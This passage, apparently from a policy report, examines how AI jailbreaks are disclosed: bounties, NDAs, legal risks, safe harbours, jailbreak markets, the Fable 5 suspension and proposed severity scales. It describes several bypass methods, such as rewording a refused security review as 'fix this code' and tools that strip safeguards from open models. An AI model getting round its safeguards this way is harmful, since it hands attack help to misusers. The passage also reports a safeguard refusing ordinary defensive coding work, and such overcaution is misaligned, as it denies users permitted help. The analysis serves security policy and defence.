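The same article by Rai, drawing on a report in The Wall Street Journal, describes a conventional security report that ended differently. Researchers at the security start-up Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to help search for flaws as part of OpenAI's bug bounty. A weakness in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's community forum, gave them access to an employee's ChatGPT account and to OpenAI's private code repository. They submitted a proposed change to the repository to prove they had access, but did not look through sensitive information.

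OpenAI reviewed its security and fixed the flaws before the story appeared in the press. Readers learned who had found the flaws, what kind of access they had gained and which outside product was involved. The report embarrassed OpenAI, but the public also learned from it that the company had fixed the flaws. Someone who had found a universal jailbreak through the GPT-5.5 biological bounty would have needed OpenAI's permission to give a newspaper a similar account.

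It is reasonable to treat the two kinds of flaw somewhat differently, because OpenAI could close the route into its repository, while blocking one jailbreak leaves related ones open. Hacktron's case still shows the value of telling people outside the company, because the weakness was in software that other organisations also use. Under terms like those of Anthropic's biological bounty, Hacktron would have needed permission even to tell the makers of Discourse.

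## What researchers and companies gain or lose by disclosing

For a start-up like Hacktron, a newspaper story about how it got into OpenAI's code may be worth more than the bounty. A doctoral student needs a paper, and a hobbyist may only want the money. So the same reporting terms can suit one finder and put off another. Developers have reasons both to welcome a report and to leave it unanswered.

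### What finders want

Academics advance by publishing results that others can check and build on. Releasing an artifact helps, because researchers who use it normally cite the paper it came from. Zou and colleagues' attack program became a standard test for new defences, which could not have happened if they had withheld it. A finding does almost nothing for an academic's career if an NDA rules out publication, however large the bounty.

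Academics also want to publish before their rivals, but another group may find the same attack during an embargo, as happened with the attack that recovered part of OpenAI's models. To support a claim to have been first, a researcher can post a cryptographic hash of the report, a short code computed from the text that does not reveal what it says. When the report is published, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed when the hash was posted. A rival who published sooner may still get most of the attention.

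Uncertainty about the rules can lead academics to disclose too little. In their proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues (2024) report that some people share sensitive findings only with close contacts, which delays disclosure and makes the work harder to reproduce, and that others avoid trouble by studying milder attacks than they otherwise would. They base these observations on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and acknowledge that the sample leaves out anyone too worried to do such research at all.

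Independent jailbreakers can gain a following by posting their successes, or money by reporting them. Either way, they usually lose the method, because the developer will try to block it. Anyone who wants to keep using a jailbreak therefore has a good reason to tell nobody. It is unclear how many people keep jailbreaks secret, since those who succeed leave no public trace.

Security firms gain publicity. An article on weak safeguards in The Indian Express quotes four outside experts by name, all of whom run or helped found AI or security companies. One heads LayerX, whose researchers found the Claude loophole the article describes. A firm that sells protection benefits when a famous product looks unsafe, though this doesn't make its findings wrong. It also benefits from an impressive figure, such as the "less than $50" that Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania needed to get harmful answers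 from six models. Firms that test models for developers have the opposite incentive, because a client they embarrass may not hire them again.

### What developers gain and fear

Developers need examples of successful attacks to improve their defences, and outsiders supply them cheaply. If nobody reports a jailbreak, the developer may learn of it only after a criminal has used it.

Confirming a report can still hurt a developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, and a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. In the biological bounties, the developer also decides whether a submission qualifies and pays for those that do, so it has both a reputational and a financial reason to judge a serious finding minor. A developer that does this too often will probably receive fewer submissions, but only if testers can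 tell. Government action is a larger risk. The US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak, so a confirmed finding can now lead to a developer losing the use of its product.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also keeps companies silent. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". In a negligence case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. If a criminal had used a jailbreak, the company could argue that it could not have foreseen the crime, but a dated report describing the same jailbreak would badly weaken that defence.

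The quoted warning concerns records that a company creates itself, such as its own test results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave extend it to reports from outsiders, where it is less convincing. If a company ignores a report, the finder still has a copy, and SpaceXAI's automated reply to Barton-Cooper shows that his message arrived. In court, a company that had investigated a report and misjudged it could at least describe what it did, while one that had ignored the report would have to explain why. American courts can also add punitive damages when a defendant knowingly disregards a serious danger.

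The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already treated poor handling of reports as a failing in itself. In 2013 it accused the phone maker HTC of having no process for receiving and handling outsiders' reports of security flaws. A year later it brought a case against Fandango, which sells cinema tickets. A researcher had warned Fandango through a customer service form that its app left payment details open to interception. Because the message contained the word "password", the system replied with instructions for resetting one and marked the warning as resolved. Both companies settled. The cases concerned customers' data, so they do not show that a developer has a legal duty to act on a jailbreak, but they make it harder to argue that a company is safe if it leaves a report unread.

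Companies also have some legal protection when they repair a flaw after an injury. US federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use the repair as proof of earlier negligence, though internal messages about the flaw may still count against the company.

A developer that already has a report is therefore probably safer answering it. Fear of liability is a more plausible reason for not opening a reporting channel, or for discouraging staff from writing down how serious a finding is. There is little direct evidence of either. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from leading AI models, then backed away after public criticism. Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. OpenAI's support suggests that it was worried about liability, but doesn't show that any company ignored a jailbreak for this reason. Reports would also go unanswered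 if a safety team was overworked.

### Two threats from the software era

Companies have also used the law against people who find flaws. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music industry group, invited the public to break several technologies it was considering for protecting music files. Contestants had to sign a confidentiality agreement to receive the prize money. Edward Felten of Princeton University and his colleagues broke most of the technologies, gave up the prize and wrote a paper.

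In April 2001 the Recording Industry Association of America warned Felten's group by letter that publishing its paper could expose it to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The group withdrew the paper from a conference and sued for the right to publish it. The industry then said it had never intended to sue, and the group presented the work in August, after the letter had delayed publication by about four months. A judge dismissed the researchers' suit because no dispute remained.

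In July 2005, Michael Lynn was due to show a security conference in Las Vegas how an attacker could take control of Cisco's internet routers. Cisco had already fixed the flaw he used in the demonstration, but Cisco and Lynn's employer, Internet Security Systems, decided to stop the talk. Cisco sent people to tear his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. The two companies sued him the same day, and within about a day he agreed not to discuss the material again. Copies of his slides soon circulated online.

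Neither threat kept the finding secret, and both drew more attention to it. But these cases are famous because the researchers resisted, and cases where a researcher gives in quietly usually go unreported. Threats can also provoke the disclosure they aim to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn vendors against making legal threats or breaking promises, citing an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

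### Account bans and US law

An AI developer can often stop a researcher without going to court. Testing a hosted model requires an account, which the developer can close if the tests break its usage policy, as tests of safeguards usually do.

Longpre and colleagues say they know of suspensions during good-faith research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They describe one case, in which an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator produced close copies of existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning. Each suspension cost him his subscription fee, and the company also blocked payment cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account. Boucher, who works on online safety, told the US Copyright Office that a service had banned him for this kind of testing. These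 reports show that suspensions and bans happen, but not how often.

The risk of a ban affects which models people test. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can run on their own computers, and on OpenAI's models, partly because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Developers with the strictest enforcement may therefore get the least outside testing. Criminals have less to lose from a ban because they don't need the same access for years of other work.

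Two US laws could support a lawsuit against a researcher. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or beyond what they are authorised to do. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing access controls on copyrighted works. It is uncertain how either law applies to someone who merely types an unusual prompt. Longpre and colleagues' examples of legal action against researchers come mostly from conventional security. Their closest AI example is OpenAI's defence against a copyright suit by The New York Times, in which OpenAI claimed that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. The newspaper was an opponent in court, but a developer could make the same claim about a safety researcher's prompts.

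Criminal prosecution is less likely, because in 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy's definition of that research covers testing a "security flaw or vulnerability", so whether it protects someone who jailbreaks a model could depend on the long-running dispute over whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Anti-fraud law is a less familiar risk. Studies of AI systems can involve deception, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) argues that this can bring back some of the criminal risk that reforms of computer-misuse and copyright law had reduced.

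### Promises not to sue or ban

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim against them and waive any conflicting terms of use. If someone else sued them, the company would make it known that they had acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. It could let universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

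They also wanted to stop companies from being the only judges of good faith. Meta and Anthropic then reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, which let them withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings they disliked. However it is worded, a company's promise also can't prevent a criminal prosecution, and in some places generating certain images is a crime, even for a test.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so anyone who used the answers to do harm would not be protected. This works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a developer can't safely wait to see what a stranger who asks for weapon instructions does with them. Having a university vouch for researchers in advance is more practical, though it leaves out people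 like Boucher and many independent jailbreakers.

After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, although the scope remained somewhat unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. By August 2025, safe harbours were common in AI reporting policies, but a policy that excludes jailbreaks may not protect the people who test for them.

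In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published standard terms that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts them promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The announcement listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but did not name any company that had adopted the terms.

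The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which is a serious gap for universal jailbreaks. If Alder has adopted the terms and Birch has not, the researcher is protected when she tests her prompt on Alder's assistant but not when she checks whether it also works on Birch's. This discourages her from finding out whether Birch needs a warning.

### Where the copyright exemption stands

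Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201. An existing exemption covers security research. In 2023 a petitioner asked for another for research on bias in generative AI, and supporters wanted it to cover other research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. NTIA, a government agency that the Office must consult, supported the idea. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued that legal risk was deterring such work. Their evidence included an open letter with more than 350 signatures.

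The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused the exemption in October 2024. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reports that the head of the Copyright Office attributed the supporters' problems to companies' control of their platforms, not to copyright law, and concluded that "an exemption would not ameliorate their concerns". An official told IPWatchdog, in *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the decision found too little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. The open letter showed that many researchers were worried, but their signatures don't show that any of them abandoned a project because of section 1201.

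Supporters still gained a legal clarification from the decision. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that AI trustworthiness research techniques do not violate section 1201, and was pleased that the final rule did so. If ordinary prompting doesn't break the law, researchers don't need an exemption for it, but they still need protection from account bans, which copyright law can't provide.

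The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). In October 2026 the Office announced that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should continue. It grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and set deadlines for comments between December 2026 and March 2027.

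Even a generous exemption would do little for people who publish artifacts, because these exemptions cover the act of getting around a protection, while section 1201 separately restricts distributing tools for doing so. Companies can also ask a website to remove such tools. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reports that GitHub, where many researchers publish their code, received more circumvention claims in 2025 than in any earlier year since it began reporting them. GitHub attributes this partly to a few very large takedowns, and the article does not link the claims to AI research.

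### What a jailbreak is worth

The biological bounties' $35,000 and $50,000 are among the largest published rewards for a single jailbreak, but most people who try for such sums earn nothing. When Anthropic invited the public to break a demonstration of its safeguards in February 2025, about 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them shared $55,000. Spread across all those hours, the money comes to just under $15 an hour, which would be poor pay for a skilled tester.

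In 2024 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, launched 0DIN, a programme that buys flaws in many developers' models and reports them to the companies affected. Rewards at launch ranged from $500 to $15,000. The programme gives people who find flaws a lawful buyer, so they don't have to rely on one developer's willingness to pay. It resembles the brokers that began buying software flaws in the early 2000s. 0DIN also sells information about AI threats to businesses, and this mix of public service and paid early warning is open to the criticism that Schneier once made of CERT/CC.

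Less is known about illegal sales. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian criminals have used jailbreaks in cyberattacks. These reports suggest demand, but they don't show that either group buys jailbreaks or what it would pay. According to the same article, Anthropic has warned that someone who finds a vulnerability and has no well-paid legitimate channel might sell it to criminals instead. That prediction is plausible, but it doesn't describe a known sale.

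In 2024, Zilong Lin and colleagues studied 212 criminal services built on language models. They recovered 182 prompts that the services used to get past the safeguards of commercial models, and estimated that one service, WormGPT, had earned about $28,000 in two months. The sellers mostly offered access to a model that would answer anything, and kept the prompt to themselves. Selling access makes commercial sense because a buyer who had the prompt could copy or resell it, and the model's developer may block the prompt at any time.

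Free alternatives probably also hold down the price of jailbreaks. The Indian Express describes Heretic, a method that strips the safeguards from open-weight models, and quotes the head of one security company as saying "now you can just do it from your phone". A criminal would have reason to pay for a jailbreak only if the best hosted models could do something the free ones could not. By contrast, an attack on the iPhone for which a broker once offered $1 million had no free substitute.

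Finders can also lose legal protection if they demand payment before sharing what they found. HackerOne excludes extortion from its general safe harbour and gives withholding findings until someone pays as an example of conduct that may fall outside its AI terms. Someone who finds a jailbreak in a product without a bounty can report it unpaid, but demanding payment first is risky.

### One jailbreak, five choices

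Suppose the researcher who found Alder's universal jailbreak has to choose between claiming the bounty, coordinating publication, posting the jailbreak immediately, selling it and staying silent. The figures below are invented except for the reward, which is Anthropic's maximum, and the chance of losing priority, which is the highest published estimate of the chance that someone else rediscovers a vulnerability in conventional software within 90 days.

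- **Bounty:** It pays $35,000, and there is a 40 per cent chance that Alder will accept the jailbreak. The NDA forbids publication either way, so the bounty is worth 0.4 × 35,000 = $14,000.
- **Coordinated publication:** A paper is worth $20,000 to her career. There is a 20 per cent chance that somebody else publishes during the 90 days, which would halve its value. Alder has a reasonable safe harbour, but there is still a 10 per cent chance of a ban or legal trouble that would cost her $20,000. The total is 20,000 − 2,000 − 2,000 = $16,000.
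- **Immediate posting:** She can't lose priority, but the chance of trouble rises to 40 per cent, so posting is worth 20,000 − 8,000 = $12,000.
- **Sale:** A criminal offers $40,000, with a 50 per cent chance of paying. There is a 25 per cent chance that she faces prosecution and loses her career, at a cost of $100,000. The result is 20,000 − 25,000 = −$5,000.
- **Silence:** She gains and loses nothing.

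The table repeats the calculation with one rule changed at a time.

| | Current rules | Alder has no safe harbour for jailbreaks | NDA allows a general account after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty with NDA | $14,000 | $14,000 | $24,000 |
| Coordinated publication | $16,000 | $10,000 | $16,000 |
| Immediate posting | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Sale | −$5,000 | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Silence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

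Under the current rules, she reports the jailbreak and publishes after 90 days. Without a safe harbour, waiting no longer protects her, so the chance of trouble after coordinated publication is also 40 per cent. The bounty then becomes her best choice. But if Alder rejects her application, or she refuses to sign the NDA, she does better posting the jailbreak at once than warning Alder first.

The last column assumes that a general account of her work is worth half as much as a full paper, and that she may publish it even if Alder rejects the submission. The bounty is then her best choice by a wide margin, and Alder can still keep the prompt secret. Alder could also make the bounty her best choice with either of two other changes, though neither would let her warn Birch. It could raise the reward to $50,000, which would bring the bounty's value to $20,000, or it could let an independent expert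 hear appeals, which would bring the value to $21,000 if it raised her chance of payment to 60 per cent.

The right terms depend on who finds the vulnerability. For an academic who values a paper at $60,000, coordinated publication and immediate posting are both worth $52,000, because losing priority is a bigger loss when the paper is worth more. The bounty would have to pay over $130,000 to compete, and permission to publish a general account would raise the bounty's value to only $44,000. This academic is unlikely to accept any NDA that rules out a full paper, so a secure embargo and a way to prove priority matter more than a larger reward.

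Under the current rules, a sale is the best choice only if the criminal offers more than $82,000. The estimated value of a sale depends heavily on the risk of getting caught. If that risk were 5 per cent instead of 25, the sale would be worth $15,000, nearly as much as coordinated publication. In that case, raising the bounty would help, and so would better detection of illegal sales.

These sums leave out her concern for other people, which probably influences many finders more than a few thousand dollars would. If she would give up $5,000 to avoid exposing the public to an unfixed jailbreak, the value to her of posting immediately falls to $7,000. She would then warn Alder before publishing, even without a safe harbour or access to the bounty.

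## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the grading of jailbreaks

None of the five choices open to Alder's researcher includes telling a government. In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached the White House two days after the model's launch, and about a day later nobody could use it. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and there was no accepted way to measure its severity. Anthropic and then an industry group have since proposed scales for grading jailbreaks.

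### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the launch several times in advance and that the government had not objected.

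Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed that month to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards using several AI agents. VPNCentral, citing SecurityWeek, reports that the claim involved sensitive questions about cyberattacks and chemistry. Pliny also posted what he described as Fable 5's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Anthropic replied that his posts did not prove a real jailbreak, and it has not confirmed that the prompt is genuine. Even if it is, posting it would matter little because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

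Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, did not publish what its researchers had found. It reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Kahn (2026), in *Fix this code*, notes that it is unclear when Amazon did so or why it was testing Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about the report. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share details. That suggests the government asked first, but Axios's sources say Amazon made the calls.

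Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. These accounts are compatible, since officials could have pressed Anthropic for hours without showing it their evidence.

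The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and placed both models under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier trained to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. CyberScoop describes this as an agreement with the Commerce Department after weeks of negotiation.

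### What the Amazon researchers did

The Amazon report was still unpublished at the height of the dispute, and a Security Conversations podcast spent about 15 minutes on why nobody had released it. Much of what the public learned came from one of the podcast's guests, Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who now runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic had asked her to review the report. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Techzine reports that she says she was the only outside expert to have read the report.

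Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues. When the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote patches, and they manually turned its output into scripts that tested those patches. A model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses.

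Moussouris denies that this was a jailbreak. She told Axios that defenders need AI models to help them in exactly this way. But it was a jailbreak by the usual definition, because rewording the request got around a refusal. Her objection is stronger as a criticism of the safeguard, which was refusing useful and fairly ordinary work.

Anthropic says the refusal was deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the company's classifiers block anyway, to make it less likely that a dangerous request gets through. Anthropic had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company classes a jailbreak as minor if it only gets a model to answer requests inside the margin. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are more serious. Anthropic classed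 the Amazon finding as minor.

### The dispute over severity

On the evening of the suspension, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the finding as a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence", though the company had reviewed a report it believed was behind the directive. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It said all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, Fable 5 gave attackers no advantage over those models for these tasks.

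However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and outsiders could not repeat it without the Amazon report. The comparison also covers only what the researchers obtained, from code whose vulnerabilities they mostly already knew. It does not show whether the same wording could have made Fable 5 find a vulnerability that no weaker model can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but easy targets were unlikely to reveal such abilities.

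The government seems to have been more worried about the model behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, a hole in Fable 5's safeguards is more alarming than the same hole in a weaker model's. But a hole that allows routine debugging help is weak evidence of one that would allow a full cyberattack.

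The Executive Brief also relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what officials based this suspicion on, and nobody has shown publicly that they were right. If they were, there was good reason to act quickly, because secrecy could no longer keep the method from attackers.

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 cybersecurity professionals signed it. Kahn quotes the letter as saying that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good at these tasks". Anthropic contradicts this by saying that Mythos 5 does such work more effectively than any other model. Moussouris also signed, but she says none of the other signatories outside the companies involved had read the report.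 The letter is good evidence of what defenders lost in the suspension but much weaker evidence of what the jailbreak could do.

Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. She was half right. By Anthropic's figures, the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Other classifiers did badly against attackers who adapted, so the 99 per cent figure is probably a poor guide to how well this one would block a different wording. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the suspension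 is hard to explain by weakness in them.

### A private report with public consequences

Amazon's report reached far fewer people than a jailbreak posted on a forum would have, yet it led to the suspension of a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The wrong part of the finding also stayed secret. By 15 June a headline had revealed the wording of the prompt, but the researchers' test code and the model's answers, which outsiders needed to judge how serious the finding was, were still private. Barton-Cooper had published the test results for his jailbreak and withheld the prompt.

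A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic thought the finding was too minor to justify either step. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. That is probably right, because narrow jailbreaks exist for every leading model. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a proof by a scientist at the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of safeguards can resist every possible prompt, and treats it as settling the matter. But Anthropic's argument doesn't help a government decide which jailbreaks do justify withdrawal.

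With an agreed measure, both sides would have known what to test. The most useful test was whether other models could do the same thing, and Anthropic ran it on a handful of models in the following two weeks. A government laboratory with the Amazon report could have done much of this testing before the letter went out, or soon enough afterwards to shorten the suspension. The export controls were also poorly matched to the danger. They restricted access by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone will misuse a jailbreak, and they took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had built it for.

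An agreed scale would not have settled who should apply it. Kahn cites Axios's report that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris may have made matters worse, because officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Those officials would presumably have rejected her grade even if she had used an agreed scale. The two sides needed to agree on a reviewer before any dispute arose.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), written at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, while Fable 5 was still offline, recommends a standing process at CAISI and the National Security Agency. The agencies would reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and grade it before the government chose a response. The government could ask for a patch, cut off public access or take an intermediate step, such as limiting access to users who had proved their identity.

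The case may also change how people use private reports. A company that wants to hurt a competitor now knows that a call to the right official can take a product off the market. No public evidence suggests that any of the companies that called the government had that motive, but the possibility gives developers a reason to distrust reports from rivals, who are often well equipped to find jailbreaks.

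### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The five CJS levels are informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

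A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth cover what an attacker gets from it, and the other two cover how soon it could cause trouble in practice. Anthropic describes the ends of each axis as follows.

| Axis | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond the tools attackers already have | 4: expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
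| Breadth of capability gain | 0: works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | 0: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full score: already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

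Capability gain concerns skill in cyberattacks, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak can therefore greatly help one expert hacker but be useless to another who is bad at prompting. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a middle step of discoverability for techniques that a competent testing team could find with ordinary effort.

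If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. The developer may not lower this level but may raise it, for example if the jailbreak reveals a serious unknown vulnerability in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another.

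Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same behaviour today would be CJS-0, since every scanner detects Log4Shell. Mitchell reports an example at the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack. Anthropic rates this prompt CJS-4.

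The Amazon finding would apparently be CJS-0 too, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The rule that ends scoring at zero gain makes the company's main argument in June part of the scale. That is a reason to examine the rule closely, though it doesn't make the rule wrong.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support, later released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the framework is meant to give developers a common method for measuring attempts to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards, so that they can see which attempts need attention. It is open for comment until 21 December, and the forum advises against relying on it before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it "strikingly similar" to the draft from Anthropic,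 a founding member of the forum.

Each axis runs from 0 to 3:

| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Roughly what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target, with no way to adapt it | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person must guide the model throughout | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
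| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of computing, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The first two scores form a severity rating and the last two a likelihood rating. Adding these gives a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, and according to Tom's Hardware it acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The forum stresses that a zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless. Developers should still deal with it under their normal policies and security ratings.

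Neither scale has an axis for the setting in which the model works. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking a model that can change a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical. CNAS's own proposal comes closer, with four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out on its own. Before Fable 5 launched, Britain's AI Security Institute needed only hours to develop a jailbreak for single answers, but days to extend it to longer tasks, according to CNAS. Anthropic maintains that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

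### One jailbreak scored twice

Suppose the researcher's universal jailbreak gets Alder's assistant to help with several unrelated kinds of cyberattack, about as well as it would with no safeguards. Finding the jailbreak took a lot of computing, and using it takes some skill. The table applies the FMF's axes to the jailbreak while it is secret, and then after she publishes the prompt while Alder's assistant is still unfixed. In the last column, she publishes the same prompt, but a free tool already does everything the jailbroken assistant can.

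| Axis | Secret | Published | Published, but a free tool does the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 | No longer matters |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | No longer matters |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | No longer matters |
| Total out of 12 | 8 | 11 | 0 |

If she also published a program that let a beginner run the attack, ease of deployment would rise to 3 and the total to 12. On Anthropic's scale, publication would raise discoverability from zero to its maximum, which could raise the provisional level.

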